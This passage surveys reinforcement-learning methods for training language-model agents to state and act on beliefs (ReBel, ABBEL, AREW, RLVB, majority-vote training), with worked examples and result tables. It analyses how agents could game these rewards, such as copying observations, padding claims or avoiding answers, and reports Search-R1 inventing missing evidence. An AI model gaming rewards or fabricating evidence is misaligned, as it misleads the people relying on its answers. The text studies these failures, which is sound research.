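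Training the belief model clearly matters, but the benefit of rewarding true claims is less clear. Using all five signals instead of only success raised the average by 18.5 points. Diversity and format alone, neither of which depends on whether a claim is true, account for 14.5 of those points. The two signals from the judge added the other 4, raising scores on Quest and Treasure but lowering the Cooking score by 13 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding only success lowered the average by just 1.5 points.

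The diversity signal could also encourage misleading labels. An agent in a fully explored house should mark nearly everything as confirmed, but it gets a higher reward for spreading its claims over all seven labels. The trained model labelled claims too cautiously. Early in attempts, 68% of the claims it marked "unknown" were true, and in later steps 54% were. This caution is safer than overconfidence, since an agent that marks a belief as uncertain has a reason to keep looking.

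Singh and colleagues report that the labels became better calibrated within an attempt. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the stated probabilities, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Lower is better, so 0.28 is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, although they describe it as below that level. Part of the error comes from their scoring, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero. A true claim marked "unknown" therefore gets close to the maximum error, although the label only means that the agent has no evidence.

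### Comparing one belief with another

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) compares rival beliefs directly, which ReBel doesn't do. A single model updates its belief from the previous belief, its last action and the latest observation, then chooses an action from the new belief without seeing the history. An error in the belief can therefore spread through the rest of the attempt. When the researchers ran three large models this way without training them, the models sometimes updated the belief wrongly or invented past observations.

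Their remedy is belief grading. Each time the model updates its belief during training, it writes at least one more version from the same context, and a grader scores each version. GRPO treats these versions as a group, so the better belief gets a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage, regardless of what happens later in the attempt. Once a belief gets a low enough grade, the grader ignores later beliefs in that attempt because they may be wrong only as a result of the earlier error.

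Lidayan and colleagues subtract the group's mean grade but don't divide by the standard deviation, to keep the extra reward from having too much influence. Suppose two beliefs receive grades of 0.52 and 0.48. Ordinary GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for grades of 1 and 0. Without the division, the advantages are +0.02 and −0.02, so a small difference in grades has little effect. This avoids the problem described earlier for consistency rewards, where lowering the weight made no difference in groups whose attempts all failed.

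They tested two graders on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Combination Lock, the agent guesses a three-character code and learns which characters are right or misplaced. A program can work out from the history which characters remain possible at each position, and the agent's belief scores 1 if it lists exactly these and 0 otherwise. With this grading, the agent made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 without it and 9.7 for an agent that saw the full history. It also needed less than half the memory of the agent with the full history.

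Few tasks have such a convenient rule. In ColBench, the agent asks a simulated user what a piece of code should do and then writes it. The grader there measures how well the same language model could reconstruct the user's latest reply from the old belief, the agent's question and the new belief:

$$\text{grade}(b_{t+1})=\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,b_t,a_t,b_{t+1})$$

Here $x$ is the task description, $a_t$ the question and $o_t$ the reply. This needs no reference answer or separate judge. Grading raised the share of tests the code passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, while an agent with the full history reached 51.9%. The share of tasks on which the code passed every test rose from 31.4% to 35.6%.

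The reconstruction grade rewards the model for remembering the reply, whether or not it draws the right conclusion from it. The belief "Her office was in Leeds, so she was born in Leeds" would get a high grade because it would help the model reconstruct the passage about the bridge engineer. Copying each reply word for word would get an even higher grade. The graded agent did write longer beliefs, and its memory use rose by 43%, although Lidayan and colleagues attribute the extra length to useful information. In a different task, they limited length with a separate penalty on the longest belief in an attempt.

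### When outcome training stops rewarding good questions

Poor beliefs can also prevent an agent from learning which actions are useful. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to ask for the information they need. An agent that ignores the answers does no better after a good question than after a bad one, so training on outcomes does little to reinforce good questions. If the agent asks bad questions, it also gets little evidence from which to learn how to update its beliefs. The paper calls this trap "information self-locking".

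A simple invented model shows how the two weaknesses hide each other. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent's question brings out the decisive fact, $u$ the chance that the agent then uses it, and $g$ the chance that it otherwise guesses right. Its success rate is

$$g+q\,u\,(1-g)$$

With $g=0.2$ and $u=0.1$, going from useless questions to perfect ones raises success only from 20% to 28%. With $u=0.9$, the same change raises it to 92%. The benefit of using evidence better depends on $q$ in the same way. Under several assumptions, Zou and colleagues prove more generally that when both abilities are low, their current levels limit the improvement from each update, so escaping the trap takes many updates.

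Their clearest evidence comes from MediQ, where the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question. When the researchers replaced every reply with "Unknown", accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, but only from 61.00% to 55.50% after outcome training. The trained agent was more often right but relied less on what the patient told it. It also kept to its initial judgement more, with its belief-consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8. An agent like this could score well on a consistency reward while making little use of the patient's replies.

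Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as good or bad and shifts credit between them. A question is good if the reply reveals something useful. A belief update is good if the agent's confidence in the correct answer rises, which the designer can check because the correct answer is known during training. If an attempt has $n^+$ good steps and $n^-$ bad ones, the advantage of each step becomes

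$$A_t+\frac{\lambda}{n^+}\ \text{ for a good step,}\qquad A_t-\frac{\lambda}{n^-}\ \text{ for a bad step}$$

If one of four questions was useful, it gains $\lambda$ and the other three lose $\lambda/3$ each. The changes add up to zero, and an attempt in which every step is good gets no change. AREW therefore avoids what Zou and colleagues call "critique chasing", the padding that an ordinary bonus for each good step can encourage. AREW leaves the task reward unchanged, but it does change which behaviour training reinforces, so consistently wrong labels would still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

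AREW did better than ordinary PPO in all 28 comparisons, which covered seven tasks, two models, and versions with and without labels for belief updates. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 66.7 points. These are three of the tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Outcome only | Questions labelled | Questions and beliefs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a user's preferences | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
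| Medical questions (MediQ) | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Hard troubleshooting | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

The MediQ figure is 50.5% here but 61% in the experiment with "Unknown" replies, presumably because the set-ups differed. Labelling belief updates as well as questions improved the result in 11 of 14 cases, so part of the gain seems to come from supervising the belief.

A test with deliberately wrong labels makes the size of these gains less certain. On the preference task, flipping 10% of the labels lowered success from 80.3% to 40.0%, but flipping 20% lowered it only to 65.0%. Labels carry no information when half are flipped, yet success was still 30.3%, well above the 18.3% for PPO. Zou and colleagues' theory predicts no benefit from random labels, so the results probably vary a good deal between runs, although the researchers present them as robustness to noise.

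An earlier method from the same group, T³, ends a training attempt once the agent's beliefs have drifted too far, so the update excludes the repetitive or uninformative actions that tend to follow. T³ requires less supervision than AREW because the designer needs a sign of drift, not a label for every step. But the agent learns less from it, because it doesn't indicate which belief would have been better. Ending an attempt early could also cut off a recovery, as in the attempt in which the agent writes "enough, it is Leeds", searches once more and finds York.

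### What each method needs

| Method | What the belief is checked against | What training requires | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBel | Later observations | A fixed list of statements and a program to check them | Choose actions with predictable results |
| Agent-BRACE | The simulator's true state | Access to that state and a judge model | Add obvious claims and vary the certainty labels |
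| ABBEL, exact grader | What the history logically allows | A rule that calculates it | Little room, if the program reads the belief correctly |
| ABBEL, reconstruction | The latest observation | Only the model itself | Copy the observation |
| AREW | The reply and the correct answer | Labels for steps, and the answer | Ask for new but irrelevant facts |
| T³ | Signs that beliefs have drifted | A way to detect drift | Avoid the signs without improving the belief |

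These weaknesses follow from how the rewards work. The experiments show little sign of agents exploiting them, apart from the longer beliefs in ABBEL and the cautious labels in Agent-BRACE. The methods that check beliefs most thoroughly also need the most hidden information. A designer has that information in a game or on a question with a known answer, but often not in real work. The agent doesn't need it after training.

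None of these experiments combined an accuracy reward with a separate reward for acting on the belief. Agent-BRACE and ABBEL make the second reward less necessary by withholding the history, so that the agent has to rely on its belief. But an agent can still accurately write "not enough" and answer anyway. A direct test would train separate agents with neither reward, each reward alone, and both, then count how many of each agent's failed attempts followed a false belief.

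## Lucky guesses, and scoring actions against the evidence

A success gate withholds the consistency reward from failed attempts, but some attempts succeed by luck. In the cups game of Sin and colleagues, the agent has lifted two of the four cups without finding the red cylinder, which is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting either cup would show where the cylinder is.

Suppose that training uses the gated formula $O(1+\lambda C)$ with $\lambda=0.5$, and that $C$ scores only what the agent does from this point on:

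| The agent writes | What it does | Chance of success | $C$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cups 2, 4" | Guesses | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "cup 4" | Answers cup 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "cups 2, 4" | Lifts another cup, then answers | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Lifting another cup earns the highest reward, even after a small penalty for the extra time. But training can reinforce only what the agent already tries. Suppose an agent writes "cups 2, 4" and guesses in 78% of attempts, writes "cup 4" and answers in 20%, and lifts another cup in 2%. Its average reward is 0.57. Lifting another cup scores 0.93 above this average and writing "cup 4" only 0.18 above it, but the agent writes "cup 4" ten times as often, so the total push toward it is about twice as strong. About 85% of the agent's groups of eight attempts contain no extra lift ($0.98^8\approx0.85$), and in those groups the only way to raise the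 average reward is to write "cup 4". The agent therefore first learns to claim more than the evidence supports. At $\lambda=0.1$ the push toward lifting is about twice as strong as the push toward "cup 4", but the groups without an extra lift still reinforce writing "cup 4".

The problem remains even when a judge compares the belief with the truth, as the judge model of Singh and colleagues does. Suppose the judge scores the share of claims that are true. If the cylinder is under cup 4, "cup 4" scores 1 and "cups 2, 4" scores 0.5. If it is under cup 2, "cup 4" scores 0 and "cups 2, 4" still scores 0.5. Both statements average 0.5, so the score doesn't favour the one that the evidence supports.

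Lucky guesses are common. Sin and colleagues call an answer premature when the evidence makes even the most probable answer less than 95% likely. By this standard, about half of the correct answers from two untrained models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were premature, as were about a third of those from Qwen3.5-4B.

Search agents can guess in ways that are harder to see. *SOAR* (2026) describes a case in which Search-R1 never retrieved a key piece of evidence, invented it, and still gave the right answer. An outcome reward gives that answer full credit. *EchoSpec* (2026) added passages that repeat a wrong answer to the search results. Eight such passages overturned 66% of the answers that Search-R1 otherwise got right, a few points more than for the model it was trained from. In another test, the researchers deleted the evidence, so the model should have declined to answer. Within 100 steps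 of training with an outcome reward, it had largely stopped declining.

### Scoring the action instead of the belief

Sin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), scores each action by what the evidence supports at that moment. The score comes from the simulator that runs the game. Since the simulator knows the rules, it can calculate the exact posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has observed:

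$$b(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(\text{observations}\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(\text{observations}\mid\theta')}$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible hiding place, $P(\theta)$ is its probability at the start, and $P(\text{observations}\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the agent's actions would have revealed what they did if the cylinder were at $\theta$. The sum covers every hiding place, so the results add up to 1. The calculation is simple in these games because each observation either rules out a hiding place or doesn't. Each cup starts at 1/4, and after two lifts cups 2 and 4 are at 1/2 each. The "verifiable belief" in the method's name is this posterior, which doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

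A program called the teacher then uses the posterior to look ahead and value each possible action. It works with the logarithm of the chance of being right. Answering now has the value $\log 0.5\approx-0.693$. Lifting a cup leads to a certain answer one step later, at a time charge of 2%, so its value is $\log 0.98\approx-0.020$. The difference is $\Delta=-0.673$, and the teacher would answer now with probability

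$$p_{\text{ans}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{6.73}}\approx0.0012$$

where $\tau=0.1$ controls how strongly the teacher prefers the better option. It divides this probability equally between cup 2 and cup 4. The agent's reward for an action $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to it:

$$R=\log\pi^*(u\mid b)$$

Either guess therefore earns $\log 0.0006\approx-7.42$, and either lift earns almost exactly 0. (The teacher treats equally good lifts as a single option, so neither loses reward because the other exists.)

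The guess scores −7.42 even if the cylinder turns out to be under cup 4, so a lucky guess isn't rewarded. The score doesn't depend on the belief the agent stated beforehand, so writing "cup 4" instead of "cups 2, 4" doesn't raise it. Once the evidence settles the answer, an unnecessary lift lowers the score by only about 0.2, so the reward discourages premature answers far more strongly than needless steps.

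The real teacher also accounts for the agent's mistakes. It measures how well the agent has answered with a given number of options left, and lowers the value of answering if that record is poor. An agent that often misreads its evidence therefore has to collect more of it.

### Comparing turns at the same point in the game

GRPO compares whole attempts, whereas RLVB stops the game at one point and has the model write many versions of its next turn. The model writes eight pieces of reasoning and continues each in four ways, each time with a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4" and an action. The weight of each version is its reward minus the average reward of the others.

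Suppose two of four versions of a turn lift a cup and the other two guess. The lifts get a weight of $0-\frac{0-7.42-7.42}{3}\approx+4.95$ and the guesses get −4.95. All four versions follow from the same evidence, and later events can't change their scores. Sin and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, partly because that would give large weights to versions with nearly equal rewards.

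An agent that answers immediately never reaches the point where two cups remain. The teacher therefore chooses about half of the agent's actions in the first set of games, and fewer later. On half of the training scenes, the researchers also add an attempt that begins with random steps. If the teacher gives an action less than a twentieth of the probability it gives its best one, training can lower that action's weight but never raise it. This prevents training from reinforcing the least bad guess when every version is a bad guess.

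These comparisons usually give the model a training signal. A group gives no signal when all its versions get the same reward, which happened in about 2% of groups for the two Qwen3-VL models and 14% for Qwen3.5-4B. With GRPO on the outcome reward, 19% to 53% of groups gave no signal even after 50 updates.

The reward ignores the belief line, but training still changes it, because each update affects the probability of the whole turn.

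### Accuracy on three benchmarks

Sin and colleagues trained the three models, which all take both images and text, on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups game, Minesweeper and a version of Sokoban with a hidden target. They tested the models on 756 new games of these kinds and on two benchmarks held out of training, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window, moves the window up to 35 times, and picks one of eight or ten candidates. RoboQuest has ten tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one. It has too many possible states to list, so it has no exact posterior. *RoboQuest* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reported that agents often stop exploring too early.

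These are average accuracies over the three models:

| Training | Belief line? | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| None | Yes | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% | 29.4% |
| Imitating the teacher | No | 28.4% | 17.1% | 38.4% | 28.0% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | No | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% | 24.6% |
| PPO, outcome reward | No | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 20.5% |
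| PPO, outcome reward and judge | Yes | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% | 33.5% |
| RLVB | Yes | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% | 42.7% |

RLVB improved every model on every benchmark, by 17.1 points on average over the untrained model. Models trained on the outcome alone, with either GRPO or PPO, scored below the untrained model. When the researchers repeated RLVB training on Qwen3.5-4B with small changes to the settings, accuracy varied by up to four points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

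The comparison somewhat favors RLVB, though. About 3.8 of the 17.1 points come from having the model write a belief line, which helps even without training, and the outcome-only models wrote no such line. Their training also didn't compare many turns at one point in the game or use the teacher to help them reach later stages. No experiment gave an outcome-trained model these advantages, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the reward itself. A second version of RLVB, with a different update rule and an added reward for the belief line, gained 10.4 points, which suggests that scoring against the posterior helps under more than one learning algorithm.

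The judge-based baseline scores beliefs against the hidden answer, much as Singh and colleagues do, and rewards the decision to answer or continue based only on the outcome. It scored 7.9 points higher than the untrained model and beat RLVB in one of the nine comparisons, RoboQuest with Qwen3.5-4B (57.1% against 54.0%). But 56% to 83% of its answers were premature, compared with 44% to 46% for RLVB. For Qwen3.5-4B, it also needed 120 GPU-hours and about 12,600 calls to the judge, while RLVB needed 74 GPU-hours and no judge.

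RLVB's gains depend heavily on whether extra steps reveal new evidence. In a task where the agent presses buttons to learn which lamp each one lights, every valid press helps, and accuracy rose from 7.4% to 58.4%. In the cups game, it rose from 35.0% to 69.8%. In a maze task where steps seldom add evidence, it rose only from 31.5% to 33.0%, and in Minesweeper it fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. The teacher, which acts on the exact posterior, solves 97.5% of HiddenGames and every Pro-Worlds game.

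### Where the gain came from

The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with all three benchmarks pooled, show how the training changed the way attempts end:

| | Untrained, with belief line | RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with sufficient evidence | 10.1% | 36.1% |
| Right, but too early | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong, too early | 72.2% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, with sufficient evidence | 2.4% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 1.9% | 9.4% |

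Lucky guesses fell from more than half of the correct answers to about a fifth. But cases where the agent had enough evidence but still answered wrongly became about six times as common, so the agent was collecting the evidence and then misreading it.

To separate these effects, Sin and colleagues grouped answers by how much evidence the agent had. Let $f(e)$ be the share of attempts that the agent answers at evidence level $e$, and $a(e)$ the share of those answers that are right. The difference between the trained model $M$ and the untrained model $B$ is then

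$$\sum_e\big(f_M(e)-f_B(e)\big)\,\bar a(e)+\sum_e\big(a_M(e)-a_B(e)\big)\,\bar f(e)$$

where the bars denote averages over the two models. The first sum is the gain from answering with more evidence, and the second is the gain from answering more accurately with the same evidence.

| | More evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
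| RoboQuest | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

All of the gain therefore came from collecting more evidence before answering. The trained agent did this by taking more steps, since each step was no more informative than before training. When both versions reached the same state in HiddenGames, the next step raised the probability of the right answer by about 15 percentage points for each.

### Acting on beliefs that are often wrong

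The agent kept going because it had started to act on its belief line. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still listed several possible answers, the share of premature answers fell from 3–68% to 0.1–2.2%. Some of the remaining premature answers were forced, because an agent in Pro-Worlds that has used all its moves can only answer.

A general reluctance to answer could also produce this drop, so the comparison with lines that name a single answer matters. In the three tasks set on a table top (cups, lamps, and finding which of four blocks slides farther), the agents answered on these shares of the turns with insufficient evidence:

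| | Line names several answers: before → after | Line names one answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9% → 0.1% | 92.4% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.9% → 0.6% | 97.5% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.2% → 0.1% | 99.2% → 81.4% |

The agents became slightly more reluctant in general, but mostly they learned to continue when their line named several answers. A consistency reward is meant to produce this behaviour, and RLVB produced it without comparing the line with the action.

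The lines themselves were more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. Sin and colleagues call a line exact if it names all the answers that the evidence still allows and no others. On HiddenGames, the share of exact lines fell from 46.8% to 41.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 48.4% to 45.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It rose from 47.8% to 60.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, but mainly because fewer of its lines were unreadable. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for all three models. On RoboQuest, where language models judged the lines, it rose clearly for two models and stayed about the same for the third.

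These averages partly reflect where the trained agent spends its time. At points in HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds that both the trained and untrained agents reached with several answers still possible, the trained agent's lines were exact more often and narrowed to one answer too soon less often. But it also spent many turns at later stages that the untrained agent seldom reached, and often kept listing several answers after the evidence had ruled out all but one.

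When the line narrowed to a single answer, that answer was often wrong. In the table-top tasks, it was right in 57% of the attempts that ended this way, and in 70% of those where the evidence was sufficient. In one cups game, the trained agent had to find an orange cylinder. It lifted three cups and correctly ruled out each one, then lifted cup 4, which hid the cylinder. It mistook the cylinder for a yellow one, wrote that only cup 5 was possible, and answered cup 5. The attempt was consistent because the agent acted on its belief at every turn, but the answer was wrong.

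The trained agent's decision to stop followed its line even when the evidence didn't support it. Over the three models in the table-top tasks, when the line named one answer, the agent answered on 78.5% of the turns with insufficient evidence and 78.6% of the turns with sufficient evidence.

The reward explains why consistency improved without better beliefs. At most points where the evidence leaves several answers open, the agent's line also lists several. Training penalises answering at those points, and the agent can easily use the line to tell when to continue. The reward affects how the agent reads an image only through the action that follows, which is a weak signal about whether a cylinder is orange or yellow. Of the four cases, RLVB greatly reduced turns with a right belief and a premature answer, but it did little to reduce turns where the agent follows a wrong belief.

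The evidence for this explanation still comes from comparing rates. Sin and colleagues estimate that acting on the line accounts for 53% to 83% of the drop in premature answers in the table-top tasks, and nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds. But they didn't edit a line to see whether the action changed, so both could depend on something else in the agent's reasoning.

A warning alone did not produce the same behaviour. When the researchers rejected an untrained agent's first answer and asked it to check its evidence, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed by less than two points on the other two benchmarks. In the table-top tasks, the agent usually repeated its answer. Letting it reason for twice as long didn't significantly change its accuracy.

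### Adding a reward for the belief line

RLVB has a variant that also rewards the belief line. It scores the line against the posterior, mainly by whether the line would lead the teacher to a good action. With two cups left, the total rewards are:

| Belief line | Action | Reward for action | With reward for line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cups 2, 4" | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| "all" | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −2.64 |
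| "cups 2, 4" | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | −7.49 |
| "cup 4" | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | −17.34 |

This looks like an improvement, since the unsupported claim "cup 4" now costs the agent more than an honest guess. But it didn't raise accuracy. The most detailed comparison uses Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with belief line | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
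| Reward for action, full training set | 36.2% | 28.7% | 61.2% |
| Reward for action, small training set | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Reward for action and line, small training set | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Reward for line only, small training set | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

With the small training set, adding the reward for the line made almost no difference on HiddenGames and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on Pro-Worlds and 9.7 on RoboQuest. Rewarding only the line left the model no better than before on HiddenGames and clearly worse on Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. That run also omitted the rule against reinforcing bad actions, because the rule depends on the teacher's rating of the action. Only one model was trained with all of these versions, but the reward for the line didn't help the other two models either.

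The lines did improve in some respects. On HiddenGames, with the small training set, 57% of Qwen3-VL-4B's lines were exact with the added reward and 39% without it. The agent also followed its lines more closely. When its line named one answer, it answered 98% of the time if the evidence supported that conclusion and 95% of the time if it didn't. Without the reward for the line, these figures were 83% and 44%. A consistency scorer would give the agent with the added reward a higher score, but that agent was also more likely to act on an unsupported conclusion.

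With the full training set and no reward for the line, the figures were 66% and 32%. Sin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent treats supported and unsupported conclusions differently, but the mix of tasks may explain part of the difference. In the maze task and Minesweeper, the evidence is almost never sufficient. When the fully trained agents' line named one answer without sufficient evidence, they answered on only 6.5% to 33% of turns in those two tasks, compared with 73% to 81% in the table-top tasks. Pooling the tasks therefore lowers the second figure. In the table-top tasks alone, the fully trained agents did not treat supported and unsupported conclusions differently.

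Rewarding accurate beliefs may still help, since the judge-based baseline, which rewards beliefs together with the outcome, did much better than PPO trained on the outcome alone. But these results show that an accurate belief line doesn't by itself teach an agent when to stop. None of the runs rewarded agreement between the belief line and the action, so how a consistency reward would have performed on these games is unknown.

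### Agents that never answer

RLVB can teach an agent to avoid answering, because it penalizes a premature answer much more than an unnecessary step. The trained models ended 19% of their HiddenGames attempts without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Almost all of these were in Minesweeper, where the agent kept taking steps that revealed little instead of giving its best guess.

The problem became much worse when the researchers had Qwen3-VL-4B play new games before every update. Each batch of games then came from a model that answered a little less often than the previous one. On the HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, the resulting agent left half of its attempts unanswered. In the maze task it gave no answer in 90 of 100 attempts, usually after 64 turns in which it had ruled out nothing. In the blocks task it gave no answer in 55 of 100 attempts, even though it had enough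 evidence every time.

Qwen3.5-4B delayed in another way, for example by turning on the spot in the maze. Sin and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the teacher reject steps that bring no evidence, along with two related changes. The share of useful steps on HiddenGames rose from 21% to 28%, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points there and 2.9 points on RoboQuest, and didn't improve on Pro-Worlds. Forcing an answer on the last turn is simpler, and it let the agent that played new games before every update solve 21 of the 98 RoboQuest attempts it had left unanswered.

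### Tasks without an exact posterior

RLVB needs a simulator that gives the starting probability of each hidden answer and the probability of each observation under each answer. For a search agent, the simulator would have to include every possible answer to a question and the chance that a search returns a given passage if that answer were correct. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) states that the exact calculation is intractable for free text. Its method instead samples several answers from a language model, groups those with the same meaning, and treats the size of each group as its probability. The agent earns a reward if the sampled answers vary less with the retrieved evidence than without it.

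This measures how certain the model is, not whether the evidence justifies that certainty. If a passage about an office in Leeds leads the model to answer "Leeds" every time, the variety falls to zero and the reward is high. Several copies of the same false claim, as in *EchoSpec*, could have the same effect.

*CIGPO* (2026) uses the known correct answer to avoid this. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of that answer before and after each passage, and the agent earns the change in its logarithm:

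$$\Delta_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{\le t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $e$ is the evidence read so far. If a passage raises the probability of "York" from 0.2 to 0.8, the turn earns $\log 4\approx1.39$, while a misleading passage about Leeds would probably earn a negative reward. The final turn still gets an ordinary score for the answer. An agent that guesses "York" early misses the rewards it could have earned by reading more, but the guess earns as much as an answer supported by evidence.

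A designer could also train an agent in a simulator and use it elsewhere, since much of what RLVB taught carried over to RoboQuest. The evidence comes from one research group, which also created Pro-Worlds, and one of its members co-wrote *RoboQuest*. The kitchen tasks are simulated too, and the agent received their results as text. Moving to web search would be a larger step. In the games used for training, observations are always true, so an agent can safely stop once they leave only one possible answer. On the web, the same habit could lead an agent to stop at the first false passage.

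## Training on consistency when success cannot be checked

A success gate requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, but for some questions nobody has a reference answer. Some researchers then reward a model only for agreement among its own answers to the same question. Their experiments show what training does when the model's own output determines the whole reward. This is also the case when a reward for acting on stated beliefs has no outcome term, as in *WorkDrive*. However, the experiments don't directly test the consistency rewards discussed so far, which compare a stated belief with the next action.

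### Rewarding the most common answer

In majority-vote training, the model answers each question several times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that gave this answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains the model on the same questions later used to test it.

Training with majority voting can work about as well as training on the correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with GRPO trained on the correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% with both.

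But Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong. They point out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

Suppose a model answers the bridge question with "Leeds" 40% of the time, "York", the right answer, 30% of the time, and various other cities 30% of the time. In a typical group of ten attempts, the four with the answer Leeds get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each Leeds attempt gets an advantage of +1.22. The three York attempts each get −0.82, the same as an attempt with the answer London.

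He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where such updates lead. If training fully optimised one round's reward, the probability $p$ of the most common answer would become

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, while all the other answers shrink in proportion. A real update goes only part of the way. If each round multiplies the odds of Leeds by 1.5, the shares change as follows:

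| Rounds of training | Leeds | York | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

After ten rounds, only about one in ten groups of eight attempts contains York. If the model had started with York at 40% and Leeds at 30%, the same process would have made it almost always right.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on majority voting by also looking at the reasoning. At each step of an attempt, their method checks which of the sampled answers the model gives the highest probability at that point. An attempt scores well if its own final answer is the most probable at most steps, and if the last step where a different answer is most probable comes early. The reward then combines these scores over all attempts that gave the same answer. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the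 attempt's final answer was the most probable at 82% of steps in correct attempts and 24% in incorrect ones.

This reward is the closest in the group to a reward for acting on a belief, and it has a similar weakness. It gives a high score to an attempt that assumes from its first line that the engineer was born in Leeds, and a low score to one that assumes this until a late check shows the birthplace was York. The method reached 68.2% and 78.4% on MATH-500, barely more than majority voting.

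### When the majority is wrong

The worked example depends on a false majority, a wrong answer that is more common than the right one. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions with a false majority rises sharply with difficulty. Majority voting is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where a model has most to learn.

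Their remedy gives more votes to attempts that pass a check. A second language model turns the calculations in an attempt into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, the attempt counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one. Suppose three attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer and four reach the same wrong answer. If two of the right attempts pass the check, none of the wrong ones do, and $\omega=3$, the right answer wins by seven votes to four.

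These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three sets of mathematics problems, from hardest to easiest:

| | Untrained | Majority vote | Tool-checked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Checking helped most on the hardest set. Within MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the easiest level and 2.0 points on the hardest. The gains on AMC and MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between runs, though Liao and colleagues found gains in the same direction with all five models they trained. Most of the total improvement came from plain majority voting, even on AIME. The check can miss an error because the program follows the attempt's reasoning. If the attempt set up the wrong equation, the program may solve it correctly and confirm the wrong answer.

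### Gains that don't last

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems, using majority voting to set the reward in one run and the correct answers in another. Majority voting at first performed as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Its reward then kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell. They tuned four settings for majority voting and for four rewards based on the model's confidence, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came at around 1,000 training steps, after about four passes through the data.

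The confidence rewards caused other problems. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token filled responses with repetition.

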